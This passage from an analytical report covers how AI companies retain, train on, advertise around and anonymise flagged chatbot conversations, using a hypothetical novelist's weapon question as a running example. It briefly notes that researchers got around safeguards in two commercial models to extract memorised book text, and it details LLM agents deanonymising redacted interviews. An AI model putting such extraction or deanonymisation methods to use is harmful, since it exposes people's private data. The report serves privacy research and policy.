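Google's policy is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's because it also sets a separate retention period for chats that people have read. Google keeps ordinary chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to three or 36 months. It keeps reviewed chats for three years, disconnected from the user's account, so a user who chose three months could have a reviewed chat kept for twelve times as long. But Google's reviewers also read chats to improve its products, so a chat can be kept for three years without anyone having thought it dangerous.

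The studies don't quite agree about Google's opt-out. King and colleagues list one in their table but write elsewhere that Google offers no clear way to opt out. Aaronson and Moreno found that an opt-out was available. If trained researchers reading the documents have trouble with this, it is unreasonable to expect the novelist to work it out before she types her question.

Meta gives itself the most discretion. It keeps information for as long as it needs to provide its products, comply with the law or "protect our or other's interests", and could keep a flagged chat for years for any of these reasons. Meta also offers no clear way to opt out of training, so it doesn't need an exception like Anthropic's.

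Microsoft was the only company that described removing particular kinds of personal information, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats before training on them. This would help the novelist a little, though her plot would still be in the training data. Microsoft also excludes chats from users it knows to be under 18. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. King and colleagues infer that OpenAI and Meta probably train on teenagers' chats by default, since both accept users from age 13 and neither describes a separate rule for teenagers.

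OpenAI used at least six documents to explain what it does with chats, including four FAQ pages. Like Google, OpenAI warns users that people may review what they type, and it discusses this review as part of training its models. The safety review in OpenAI's account of violence cases is a different process. The studies do not establish whether a chat in one kind of review can move to the other.

Because of these gaps, it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic treats flagged users worst. ConductAtlas calls Anthropic's exception unique among 325 platforms, but that only means its software found no similar clause elsewhere. Another company might train on flagged chats under a general right to improve its services or prevent misuse, without mentioning flags. Anthropic has at least told users that the exception exists and how long it keeps the text. It gets more criticism for this than a company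 that stays vague, so other companies have little reason to follow its example.

Christakis's complaint about settings labelled "help improve" also applies here. If a company's policy does not separate safety work from other uses, a user who turns off the setting cannot tell which uses she has stopped.

King and colleagues recommend that the law require companies to ask before they train on anyone's chats. This would change a great deal for ordinary users, since most people never change a default setting. It would not necessarily help the novelist. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic asked users first but could still train on flagged chats without their agreement. To protect those chats, legislators would have to write a separate rule.

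### Permission and practice

The three comparisons rest mainly on what companies publish, and none of the researchers inspected a training set. King and colleagues found that the policies give no details of how any company stores and processes chats, or when it separates them from users' identities. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of flagged chats a company trains on, or whether it deletes them when the stated retention period ends.

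Aaronson and Moreno instead questioned the chatbots themselves, comparing older and newer versions of each. One question was whether their makers train on personal data. According to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the company trains on conversations only if users opt in. According to the later GPT-5, it may do so unless they opt out. The policies that King and colleagues read support the second answer. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots are not built to give verified information about themselves, and these two answers illustrate this. A user who asks a chatbot what will happen to her refused request should not rely on the reply.

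Journalists have occasionally found out more by talking to reviewers. King and colleagues cite a 2025 *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information identifying users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. The case shows that reviewers may see a lot that users would never guess from the policy. It is little evidence of who reads flagged chats, because these contractors were helping to train Meta's AI, not investigating threats.

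Even a company that follows its policy exactly could let flagged chats influence its public model. Suppose Anthropic trains an internal generative model on flagged conversations, as its policy allows, and then uses that model to write training examples for Claude. Some of what the users wrote might appear in those examples, even though no flagged chat entered Claude's training data directly. Using the examples to teach Claude better refusals would still serve only safety, but using them to teach Claude to write better thrillers would not. The policy's current wording doesn't clearly address the second use.

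An auditor with access to the company's systems could at least check whether chats that reviewers had dismissed went directly into training. She could search the training sets for a sample of those chats, including the sets that the company classes as safety work. At Anthropic, the missing user IDs need not prevent this search, because the company can restore them.

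## Advertising and the flagged conversation

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan. If the novelist uses either plan, OpenAI's rules should keep advertisements away from her question about the concert hall. But no published rule stops OpenAI from using that question to choose the advertisements she sees next week. OpenAI promises not to show her chats to advertisers, though an advertiser may still learn something if she clicks on an advertisement.

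### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists what the system considers when choosing advertisements. The system compares the subject of the current conversation and what the user seems to want with each advertisement's text, the page it links to and the advertiser's "context hints", which describe conversations where the product may be relevant. Somebody asking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user, and the advertisements the user has hidden or clicked.

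OpenAI then filters out some advertisements. It shows none to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, and none in Temporary Chats or in conversations it considers unsuitable.

According to a separate page for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI ranks eligible advertisements in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The page doesn't give the formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a writing course bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a ticket seller bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The course wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click. A company that knows more about the novelist can estimate relevance better, so her past chats are worth money to it even if no advertiser reads them.

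### Advertisements beside a dangerous request

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, treat content that breaks the company's usage rules as unsuitable for advertising. They also list attack planning, serious crime, attempts to get around safeguards, and discussions of weapons, including how to acquire or use them. So neither the attacker nor the novelist should see an advertisement beside the question about the concert hall. Presenting such content as fiction "does not automatically make it eligible". But a passing reference may not be enough to block advertisements, so they could appear in a chat about the marriage of the novelist's hero, even if it mentions that he keeps a gun in his desk.

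This rule depends on the subject of the conversation, and the policy doesn't mention safety flags. A chat full of swearing may be unsuitable for advertising without being dangerous. Still, most flagged chats probably fall under one of the listed subjects. The most likely exceptions are chats that seem dangerous only when read together, such as weeks of complaints about an employer that each look ordinary.

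OpenAI describes such content as "brand-unsafe" and says the rule helps advertisers avoid appearing next to it. OpenAI has another rule for users in difficulty, such as those who are grieving, seriously ill or short of money, because an advertisement could feel intrusive to them. Dangerous requests mostly come under the brand rule, which protects advertisers at least as much as users.

OpenAI can also narrow these rules. In its launch announcement, published in Romanian as *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), it ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". In April it stopped blocking advertisements by default when users seek medical, legal or financial advice, but kept the ban for sensitive personal conversations.

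### Can the request influence later advertisements?

OpenAI's advertising policies bar advertisements from certain conversations but don't bar OpenAI from using those conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere. The users' help page says that personalisation draws on "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience", but doesn't explain how OpenAI selects them. OpenAI may well leave dangerous requests out of these signals, but it hasn't promised to.

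The focus on brands may explain the gap. A hotel chain has no reason to be embarrassed if its advertisement appears in a chat about weekend breaks, whatever the user asked last week.

If the novelist asked for a hotel in the city where her book is set, and the system offered her concert tickets because of her earlier question, it would do her little harm. She is also unlikely to see advertisements for guns, because OpenAI rejects weapons advertising. The main objection is still that OpenAI would profit from a chat its staff had read for safety. The attacker matters less, since OpenAI should have closed his account if its reviewers recognised the danger. A rule about later advertisements would therefore mainly protect people whom the reviewers had cleared.

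The help page lists past chats among the signals OpenAI uses to choose advertisements, and the flagged conversation is one of those chats. The page doesn't list safety flags or reviewers' notes, so if the list is complete, OpenAI doesn't use the flag itself to choose advertisements.

The novelist can avoid most of this by turning personalisation off. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, which describes an August notice to users, the system then uses the current topic and limited context such as general location and device type. She can also delete her advertising data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days.

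The outcome is less clear if she leaves personalisation on but turns off the separate setting for past chats and memory. OpenAI says it will then not use those chats for her advertisements, but it also lists "personalized model responses" in the current chat among its advertising signals. If ChatGPT mentions the thriller from memory while recommending a hotel, the advertising system might use that mention.

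### What an advertiser can learn from a click

OpenAI says it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never chats, names or email addresses. But a click takes the user to the advertiser's website, and the link can carry information to that site.

OpenAI has advertisers sort their ads into groups by theme or intent. For each group, advertisers can write context hints and add a tracking parameter, a short label at the end of the web address that stays there after a click. A security training firm might create a group for people asking how venues search their visitors, and label its links "venue-searches". If the novelist clicks one, the firm can tell from the label which group the ad was in. If she then enters her email address to get a brochure, the firm can attach the probable topic of her chat to her name, even though OpenAI has shared none of the chat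 itself.

The firm could be wrong about her, because context hints only guide the matching. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, found in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that about one in seven advertisements had no connection to the topic of the prompt. OpenAI's placement rules should also keep the firm's advertisement away from her most dangerous question. However, if the system matches hints against past chats, which OpenAI neither confirms nor rules out, the advertisement could appear in the chat about hotels. If she clicked on it there, she might reveal a subject that OpenAI would not have let the firm advertise beside.

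Advertisers can also target particular people. The news site 404 Media bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to test what OpenAI would allow (Cox, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, 2026). It could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI would match to its users. OpenAI told 404 Media that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026).

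An advertiser can target a list of people only if the list matches at least 25,000 users, though it can use a shorter list to exclude people. PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that a small target list would concentrate advertisements on a few identifiable people. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the audience must still contain 25,000 people after exclusions, so an advertiser can't upload a long list and then exclude everyone except the novelist. This minimum makes it harder to single her out, but it doesn't protect her once she clicks an advertisement and gives the advertiser her name.

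Some chatbots leak information without the user clicking anything. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 of 20 popular chatbots shared the web addresses or identifiers of conversations with outside advertising, analytics or social media services, and several exposed users' names or email addresses. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports similar results from the Spanish research institute IMDEA. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active. A chat title such as "Sneaking a weapon into a concert" would reveal the subject of a dangerous request, though an identifier alone may mean little to the service that receives it.

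### Other companies' rules

Meta restricts which chats it uses to choose later advertisements, while OpenAI's published rules contain no such restriction. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use chats with its AI to choose advertisements but said it would leave out conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. Its list did not include violence or crime. The exclusion would therefore cover the novelist's question about a rash but not her question about the concert hall.

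*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google began putting advertisements in its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by that December. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) says that in January Google had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, which is a separate product. That doesn't settle whether a flagged Gemini chat could affect what the user sees on Google's other services.

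Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI planned to put advertisements in Grok's answers. It is unclear how either company treats dangerous requests when it places or personalises advertisements. IMDEA's study found one leak at xAI, where the pages users create to share a Grok conversation sent a screenshot to TikTok.

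Anthropic promised in July 2026 that Claude "remains ad-free" and that the company doesn't sell users' data. As long as it keeps these promises, no outside advertiser can appear beside a flagged Claude chat or pay to benefit from one. Anthropic does promote its own services to users, and in the same announcement it mentions tailored recommendations but doesn't say whether it uses chats to tailor them. OpenAI is more explicit, saying that for its own marketing it shares identifiers such as IP addresses and scrambled email addresses with social networks and advertising platforms, but not conversations.

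### What the audits tested

Researchers have measured how often advertisements appear in ChatGPT and who sees them, but they have not yet shown whether a sensitive chat changes the advertisements that follow it.

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the most careful audit of ChatGPT's advertisements in August 2026, which Communicate Online describes in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so an increase of $50,000 would cut them to roughly a third.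 The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

They couldn't say why income mattered. If the pattern holds for real users, the lack of a rule on flagged chats would also put poorer people at greater risk, especially since they are less likely to pay for an ad-free plan.

Marketing companies have studied narrower questions with larger samples. Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. This probably doesn't breach OpenAI's promise about health, because the prompts were commercial and OpenAI's ban now covers personal health conversations rather than health as a subject.

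The nearest thing to evidence about sensitive traits comes from a much smaller company, DeepAI. The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported that its journalists had received advertisements based on sensitive characteristics in DeepAI's chatbot. It showed eleven examples to DeepAI's founder, who said that one of the company's advertising partners, Thrad, had not served them. Another partner, Koah, denied serving them. Eleven advertisements can't establish how the system chose them, but the case shows that when a company sells a chatbot's advertising space through several intermediaries, it can be hard to find out even who placed an advertisement, let alone what data they used.

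*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested advertisements included in a chatbot's answers. Many more participants tried to ask the chatbot about the advertisements, or to have it remove them, than clicked on the disclosure link. *Ads that Talk Back* also warns that a company could use what people tell a chatbot to target them elsewhere, where they would be unlikely to make the connection.

Researchers could test directly whether flagged chats affect the advertisements a user sees later. They would create pairs of accounts with the same history, except that one account in each pair had also asked about a barred subject. Both would then ask about hotels and recipes, with personalisation on for half of the pairs, and the researchers would compare the advertisements. Gambling would be a safer subject than a planned attack, because OpenAI bars advertisements from discussions of gambling but is unlikely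 to call the police about them. A simpler check is also possible, because ChatGPT lets users see the topics it uses to personalise their advertisements, and researchers could look for the barred subject there. Its absence would not prove much, since the list may leave out some signals.

### Excluding a chat without revealing the flag

To keep flagged chats out of advertising, the company has to make the advertising system treat them differently, which can itself reveal the flag. The crudest method is to send the system a label marking the user's chat as about weapons. The advertising system would then hold a list of suspects, which is worse than holding a list of people interested in concert tickets.

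A single yes-or-no answer reveals much less, as long as it covers many possible reasons. OpenAI's list of unsuitable subjects would work well for this because it ranges from terrorism to profanity and grief. Someone who saw only a "no" could not tell whether the user had planned an attack or lost a parent.

The company could also run the check before the chatbot contacts the advertising system. The chatbot would then request an advertisement only for conversations that passed, so the advertising system would have no record of the others. An employee who could see both the user's activity and the advertisements shown to the user might still notice that some were missing, but most replies have no advertisement anyway. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found advertisements in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses.

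Suppose that 1% of conversations are unsuitable for advertising, and that each reply in any other conversation has an independent 13% chance of carrying an advertisement. One reply without an advertisement raises the probability that the conversation is unsuitable from 1% to only about 1.15%, while twenty such replies raise it to about 14%. The absence of advertisements is therefore stronger evidence in a long conversation, but the conversation might be unsuitable because of profanity rather than a dangerous request.

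A flag is harder to hide if it comes after the chat has been used for advertising. A classifier may flag a chat days after the advertising system has added its subject to the user's interests, and an instruction to delete that subject would reveal the flag. The company could instead rebuild every user's list of interests each night from the chats that are still allowed. The flagged chat would then drop out without a special instruction, although anyone who compared the old and new lists could still see what had been removed.

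A better approach might be to let the system learn only from a short list of commercial subjects, such as cooking and travel. Chats about weapons would never qualify, whether or not anyone had flagged them. The company could go further and ignore past chats, as OpenAI already does for users who turn personalisation off. The system would still need to check the current conversation, but no flag would have to carry over to later ones. However, the company would probably earn less from its advertisements.

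Excluding a flagged chat from an advertising profile may not hide the user's interest in its subject. The novelist has probably asked a dozen other questions about stage doors, guards and crowds that no classifier would flag. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) warns that chatbots can build detailed profiles from routine prompts, including traits the user never stated. A rule limited to flagged chats would keep the most revealing one out of her profile, but the system could still infer roughly what she had asked about from the rest.

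### Laws on advertising from chats

Existing laws offer only partial protection. In the European Union, the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. The Digital Services Act bans advertisements based on sensitive data, but the ban may not cover chatbots. It applies to online platforms, defined as services that store information and spread it to the public at a user's request, and a private chat doesn't obviously fit. For now, OpenAI's choices matter more in Europe, since it did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

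California lets people opt out of having a business share their data for advertising based on their activity across different companies' services. This doesn't stop OpenAI from using a ChatGPT conversation to choose which ads to show in ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could punish OpenAI if the company secretly sold chats after promising not to. Its case would be weaker if OpenAI used flagged chats to personalise ads, because OpenAI has made no specific promise about that.

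The American bills would do more, though the Youth AI Privacy Act covers only minors. The advertising bans in the model bill and the People-First Chatbot Act would cover all of the novelist's chats, so the company would not need to tell the advertising system which ones to leave out.

But the model bill also bars companies from using a chat to decide whether to show an advertisement at all. Read literally, this rule would stop a company from checking a conversation for signs of suicide or violence so that it can withhold advertisements. The company would have to show advertisements in every kind of conversation or in none. Legislators could fix this by letting companies use a chat to withhold an advertisement, as long as they keep no record of the reason.

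## Experiments on anonymising conversations and on what trained models reveal

Anthropic removes the user's ID from a flagged chat before training on it, but it can put the ID back. In an earlier version of its privacy policy, the company reserved the right to "re-identify the materials" if it needed to enforce its rules against the user.

This is only pseudonymisation, which falls short of what anonymised reuse requires, but it is still useful. The engineers who train a classifier don't see who wrote each chat, and if one of them comes across a real plan for an attack, the company can find its author.

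Destroying the link to her ID would not anonymise the chat either. As long as Anthropic keeps the original, anyone with access to both copies could search for an unusual sentence from the training copy and find her account. The company would also have to change the chat's wording.

### Removing names and numbers

The simplest way to anonymise conversations is to have software replace names and numbers with labels. OpenAI released a free tool for this, Privacy Filter, in April 2026 and uses a fine-tuned version internally. The tool scores each word or part of a word against eight categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the passage, so that it masks whole names rather than parts of them.

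Suppose the novelist writes:

> I'm Nora Quill, nora@quill.example. I teach woodwork in a prison in the north of England, and my first thriller, about a blind piano tuner, came out last spring. In the sequel he has to sneak a weapon into a crowded concert hall. How would he do it?

A tool that applied these categories perfectly would mask her name and email address and leave the rest. Perhaps fifty people teach woodwork in prisons in the north of England, and a few hundred writers published a first thriller last spring, but she is probably the only person in both groups. Anyone who searches for a thriller about a blind piano tuner will find her name on the cover.

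OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". In the tool's model card, OpenAI (2026) reports that the tool found 98% of the personal details in a standard test set, but did much worse on sentences that OpenAI generated to probe its weaknesses. When a sentence contained no clue to what a detail was, the tool found 58% of the details and only 21% of the addresses. When a clue came just before the detail, it found 86%. It missed more when the clue came much earlier in the text, which is a problem for a chat that runs to twelve chapters.

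Redaction tools also miss a lot of sensitive information in real chats. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. The curators had already run a redaction tool over the collection, but a second tool still detected personal identifiers in more than 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the danger, because the second tool also picked up the names of fictional characters and mistook some computer code for web addresses. But almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that these tools don't look for.

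Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much an outsider could learn from redacted chats. The outsider has the redacted collection and knows three facts about someone in it. A search program finds the chat that best matches those facts, and a language model then checks how much of the original content that chat reveals. After Microsoft's commercial tool had redacted WildChat, the program found the right chat 82% of the time, compared with 97% before redaction. By the researchers' measure, the outsider could still learn 74% of the content, only 11 percentage points less than the 85% they could learn without redaction.

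These findings fit the argument in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that redaction can't guarantee privacy in free text, because whether a detail is private depends on its context.

### Identifying the writer from what is left

The outsider in Xin and colleagues' study already had a person in mind. Finding a name from the text alone is harder. By 2024, Staab and colleagues had shown that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. In 2026, researchers gave models a search engine and asked them to name the writer.

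Several of them used 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals about their work. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication and found the publication for six of them. Some of these scientists had not described their projects fully at first, but the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough detail to identify them. A chatbot that asks the novelist about her hero so that it can give better advice could make her identifiable in the same way.

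Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that the results could be checked against real names. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

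Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify cautious users less often. They also cite research in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

How easily someone can be identified from an anonymised conversation depends largely on how much information about them is already online. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had publicly introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named 47–48% of these people. But when Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names. A published novelist is closer in this respect to the people on Reddit, while someone venting about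 a colleague is probably closer to Anthropic's interviewees.

Wen and Li also tested redaction on 143 of the fictional interviews that at least one model had already solved. Masking names changed less than half a percent of the text and reduced the models' average success rate from 75% to 62%, but the best model still identified 85% of the people. The models identified people mostly from ordinary phrasing, such as a description of a job together with a project and a period of time, much like the novelist's prison and piano tuner.

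Redaction that works now may fail later, because a company can't test an anonymised chat against models that don't exist yet. On the masked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 27% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 79% at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison exaggerates the progress, since GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for its time.

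Wrong attributions can also do harm. If someone obtains the novelist's redacted chat and a model attributes it to another thriller writer, that writer may have to explain a weapons question she never asked.

All these experiments assume that the attacker has the text. A company's training data isn't on the open web, so the people who could try these attacks on a flagged chat are mainly staff, contractors, hackers who steal the data, and authorities who demand it.

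### Rewriting the chat

A language model can rewrite a chat so that fewer details point to one person, instead of masking names. Li, Wen and Li (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, chosen because an AI agent had identified the interviewee or narrowed the search to a few people.

The paper's own method, AURA, first has a model with web search list the details that could identify the interviewee. A model then rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. This process identifies the risky phrases, which AURA masks in the original. AURA then generates several sets of vaguer replacements and tests each version for leaks and lost content. It picks the most private version or, if there is a tie, the one that loses the least content.

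Three models then tried to identify the interviewees. The ranges in the second column run from the least successful model to the most successful. The last column covers 4,758 pairs, each combining a fact about an interviewee with a fact about their answers, and shows how many pairs another model could still recover.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and numbers | 26–40 | 96% |
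| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting against a fixed list of eight traits | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The detailed instructions did worse than the short ones, probably because they told the model what to preserve as well as what to change. AURA beat the older method of repeated rewriting on both measures, so better techniques can reduce the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. But AURA still lost about a quarter of the information and offers no guarantee against stronger models.

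A rewritten version of the novelist's message might read, "I teach, and I have published a novel. In the next one, the hero has to get a weapon into a public event." This hides her identity fairly well and still shows that she is writing fiction, which partly answers the objection that an anonymised novelist looks like an attacker.

However, the classifier flagged her original words and might not flag the new ones. In that case, the rewritten chat would be useless as an example of a false alarm. The company could run the classifier on both versions and keep only rewrites that get a similar score.

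Another option is to replace true details with false ones, such as saying that the novelist teaches pottery in Wales. Wen and Li found that this cut the models' average success rate at identifying people from 75% to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details could also lead to a real potter being mistaken for the novelist.

Rewriting seems best suited to small numbers of chats, such as the anonymised examples that OpenAI has promised for its safety report. Once those are published, readers could try to identify the users by searching online. But staff can check a few dozen examples by hand, which they can't do for a training set of a million chats.

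### Totals and synthetic copies

A company can also discard the text and keep only totals, such as the number of flagged chats about concert venues each month. Systems that monitor chats in aggregate rely on this idea. A small total can still identify someone. If a report lists one flagged chat from a prison teacher, her colleagues may guess whose it was. The usual remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size. But a company can't use totals to train a classifier to recognise false alarms.

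The company could fine-tune a model on flagged chats and have it write new ones to use as training data. These synthetic chats would resemble the originals as a group, but none would correspond to a particular user.

Xin and colleagues tried this with WildChat. Their outsider could learn only 17% of a chat's content from the synthetic collection, compared with 74% after redaction. But the synthetic chats were less coherent than the originals and covered a noticeably different mix of subjects. With medical notes, where the researchers had guided the model by giving it the exam question that belonged to each note, the outsider could still learn 48%.

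The experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019. A current model would write better chats, but it might also memorise more of the originals. The model has to learn from the novelist's chapters before it can imitate them, so a blind piano tuner with a weapon could appear in the chats it writes.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that D′ lacks the novelist's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

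Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because her record was included. Delta (δ) is a small allowance added to that limit, roughly the probability that the limit fails. Apart from that allowance, her record makes no difference if ε is 0, and can make a result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely if ε is 2. With ε at 2, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that her text was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most about 7%, however closely they study the finished model.

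To do this, the company limits how much each example can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. The noise hides any one example, but it also makes the model worse.

For *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at Google entirely with differential privacy, with ε at most 2 and δ at about one in nine billion. They gave it the beginnings of roughly a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them correctly. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had repeated some. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

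The guarantee also applies only to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, rather than to a person. If the novelist's chat fills five sequences, the simplest way to extend the limit to the whole chat is to multiply ε by five, to 10. The chat could then make a result e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, which could raise someone's certainty from 1% to over 99%. This is a worst case, but it means that the formal guarantee no longer protects her much. A company could treat everything one user writes as a single record, but it would have to add more noise.

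Xin and colleagues added differential privacy to their synthetic WildChat chats. Even at an ε of 1,024, where the formal limit is meaningless, the share of content that the outsider could learn fell from 17% to 12%. Lowering ε to 3 did not reduce that share further, but it left the mix of subjects further from the original than an even spread across all subjects would have been.

Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested a tool that swaps individual words under differential privacy. At its strictest setting, nobody could identify any of the 53 interviewees or recover any useful information. At the loosest setting, 59% of the information survived, and the three models identified between four and ten people. The tool's ε applies to each word, so it isn't directly comparable with VaultGemma's.

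Differential privacy may also make safety classifiers worse at detecting people who plan attacks. It adds noise to limit what a classifier can learn from each user, but not what it can learn from a large group, such as thousands of novelists asking about weapons. Few users plan attacks, so the noise may obscure the rare examples that are most important for training the classifier.

### What a trained model can repeat

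If the company trained the chatbot on the novelist's chat, the chatbot might repeat parts of it to strangers, even though the public can't read the training data directly.

Language models can repeat their training data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to reproduce training data.

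In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. These extractions were among their most successful, and they recovered 10% or less of most books they tried.

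This shows that the safeguards on commercial chatbots do not reliably stop them from repeating training data, but it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would repeat a flagged chat. The web contains many copies and quotations of a famous novel, and models remember repeated text much better. The novelist's unpublished chapters might appear in the training data only once. Ahmed and colleagues also started each extraction with a genuine passage from the book, and a stranger wouldn't have a passage from her chapters.

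A company would more likely use flagged chats late in training, when it teaches the model how to respond and what to refuse. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied data from this stage in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They had one open model, OLMo 2, generate a large number of texts and compared them with its published training data. Many were near copies, such as the same maths problem with the same answer but different wrong options. Barbero and colleagues estimate that a conventional comparison of the characters would undercount the repeated material at least tenfold.

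This matters for the novelist because someone could steal her plot without copying a sentence. A company that checked its model only for exact quotations might miss that its chatbot was suggesting her twist to other thriller writers. Barbero and colleagues also point out that training a model on another model's output partly trains it on that other model's training data. This makes it more plausible that flagged chats could reach Claude through Anthropic's internal models.

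However, their method requires control over how the model receives its input, which users of commercial chatbots don't normally have. None of these researchers looked for flagged chats, and their results don't show that any chatbot has leaked one. The results don't show that flagged chats are safe either, because a model may still contain text that researchers failed to extract.

A company could fairly easily measure the risk that a model will reveal the flagged chats it was trained on. Before training, the company would mix invented chats in with the flagged ones and put a random phrase that exists nowhere else in each invented chat. After training, it would try to get the model to complete the phrases. Researchers already use such "canaries" to study memorisation, and an outside auditor could run the test without reading any users' chats.

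The risk is much lower if the company trains only a classifier on flagged chats. A classifier returns a score, so it can't reproduce the novelist's chapters. Someone with access to the classifier might still work out that her text was in the training data, but only if they already had the text.

### When European law treats a chat as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If the novelist's chat qualifies, she has no right under the GDPR to have the company delete it, and purpose limitation no longer restricts its use. A company therefore gains a lot by calling a chat anonymous, and if it does so wrongly, the novelist loses protections she should have had.

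Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, including singling them out. Relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a method doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

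The experiments make this test harder to pass. A company could argue that nobody would bother to identify a writer when doing so took a skilled investigator many hours, but that argument is harder to make when a search costs a few dollars. The test applies to each text separately, though, so a rewritten chat that reveals only a job and a hobby could still pass.

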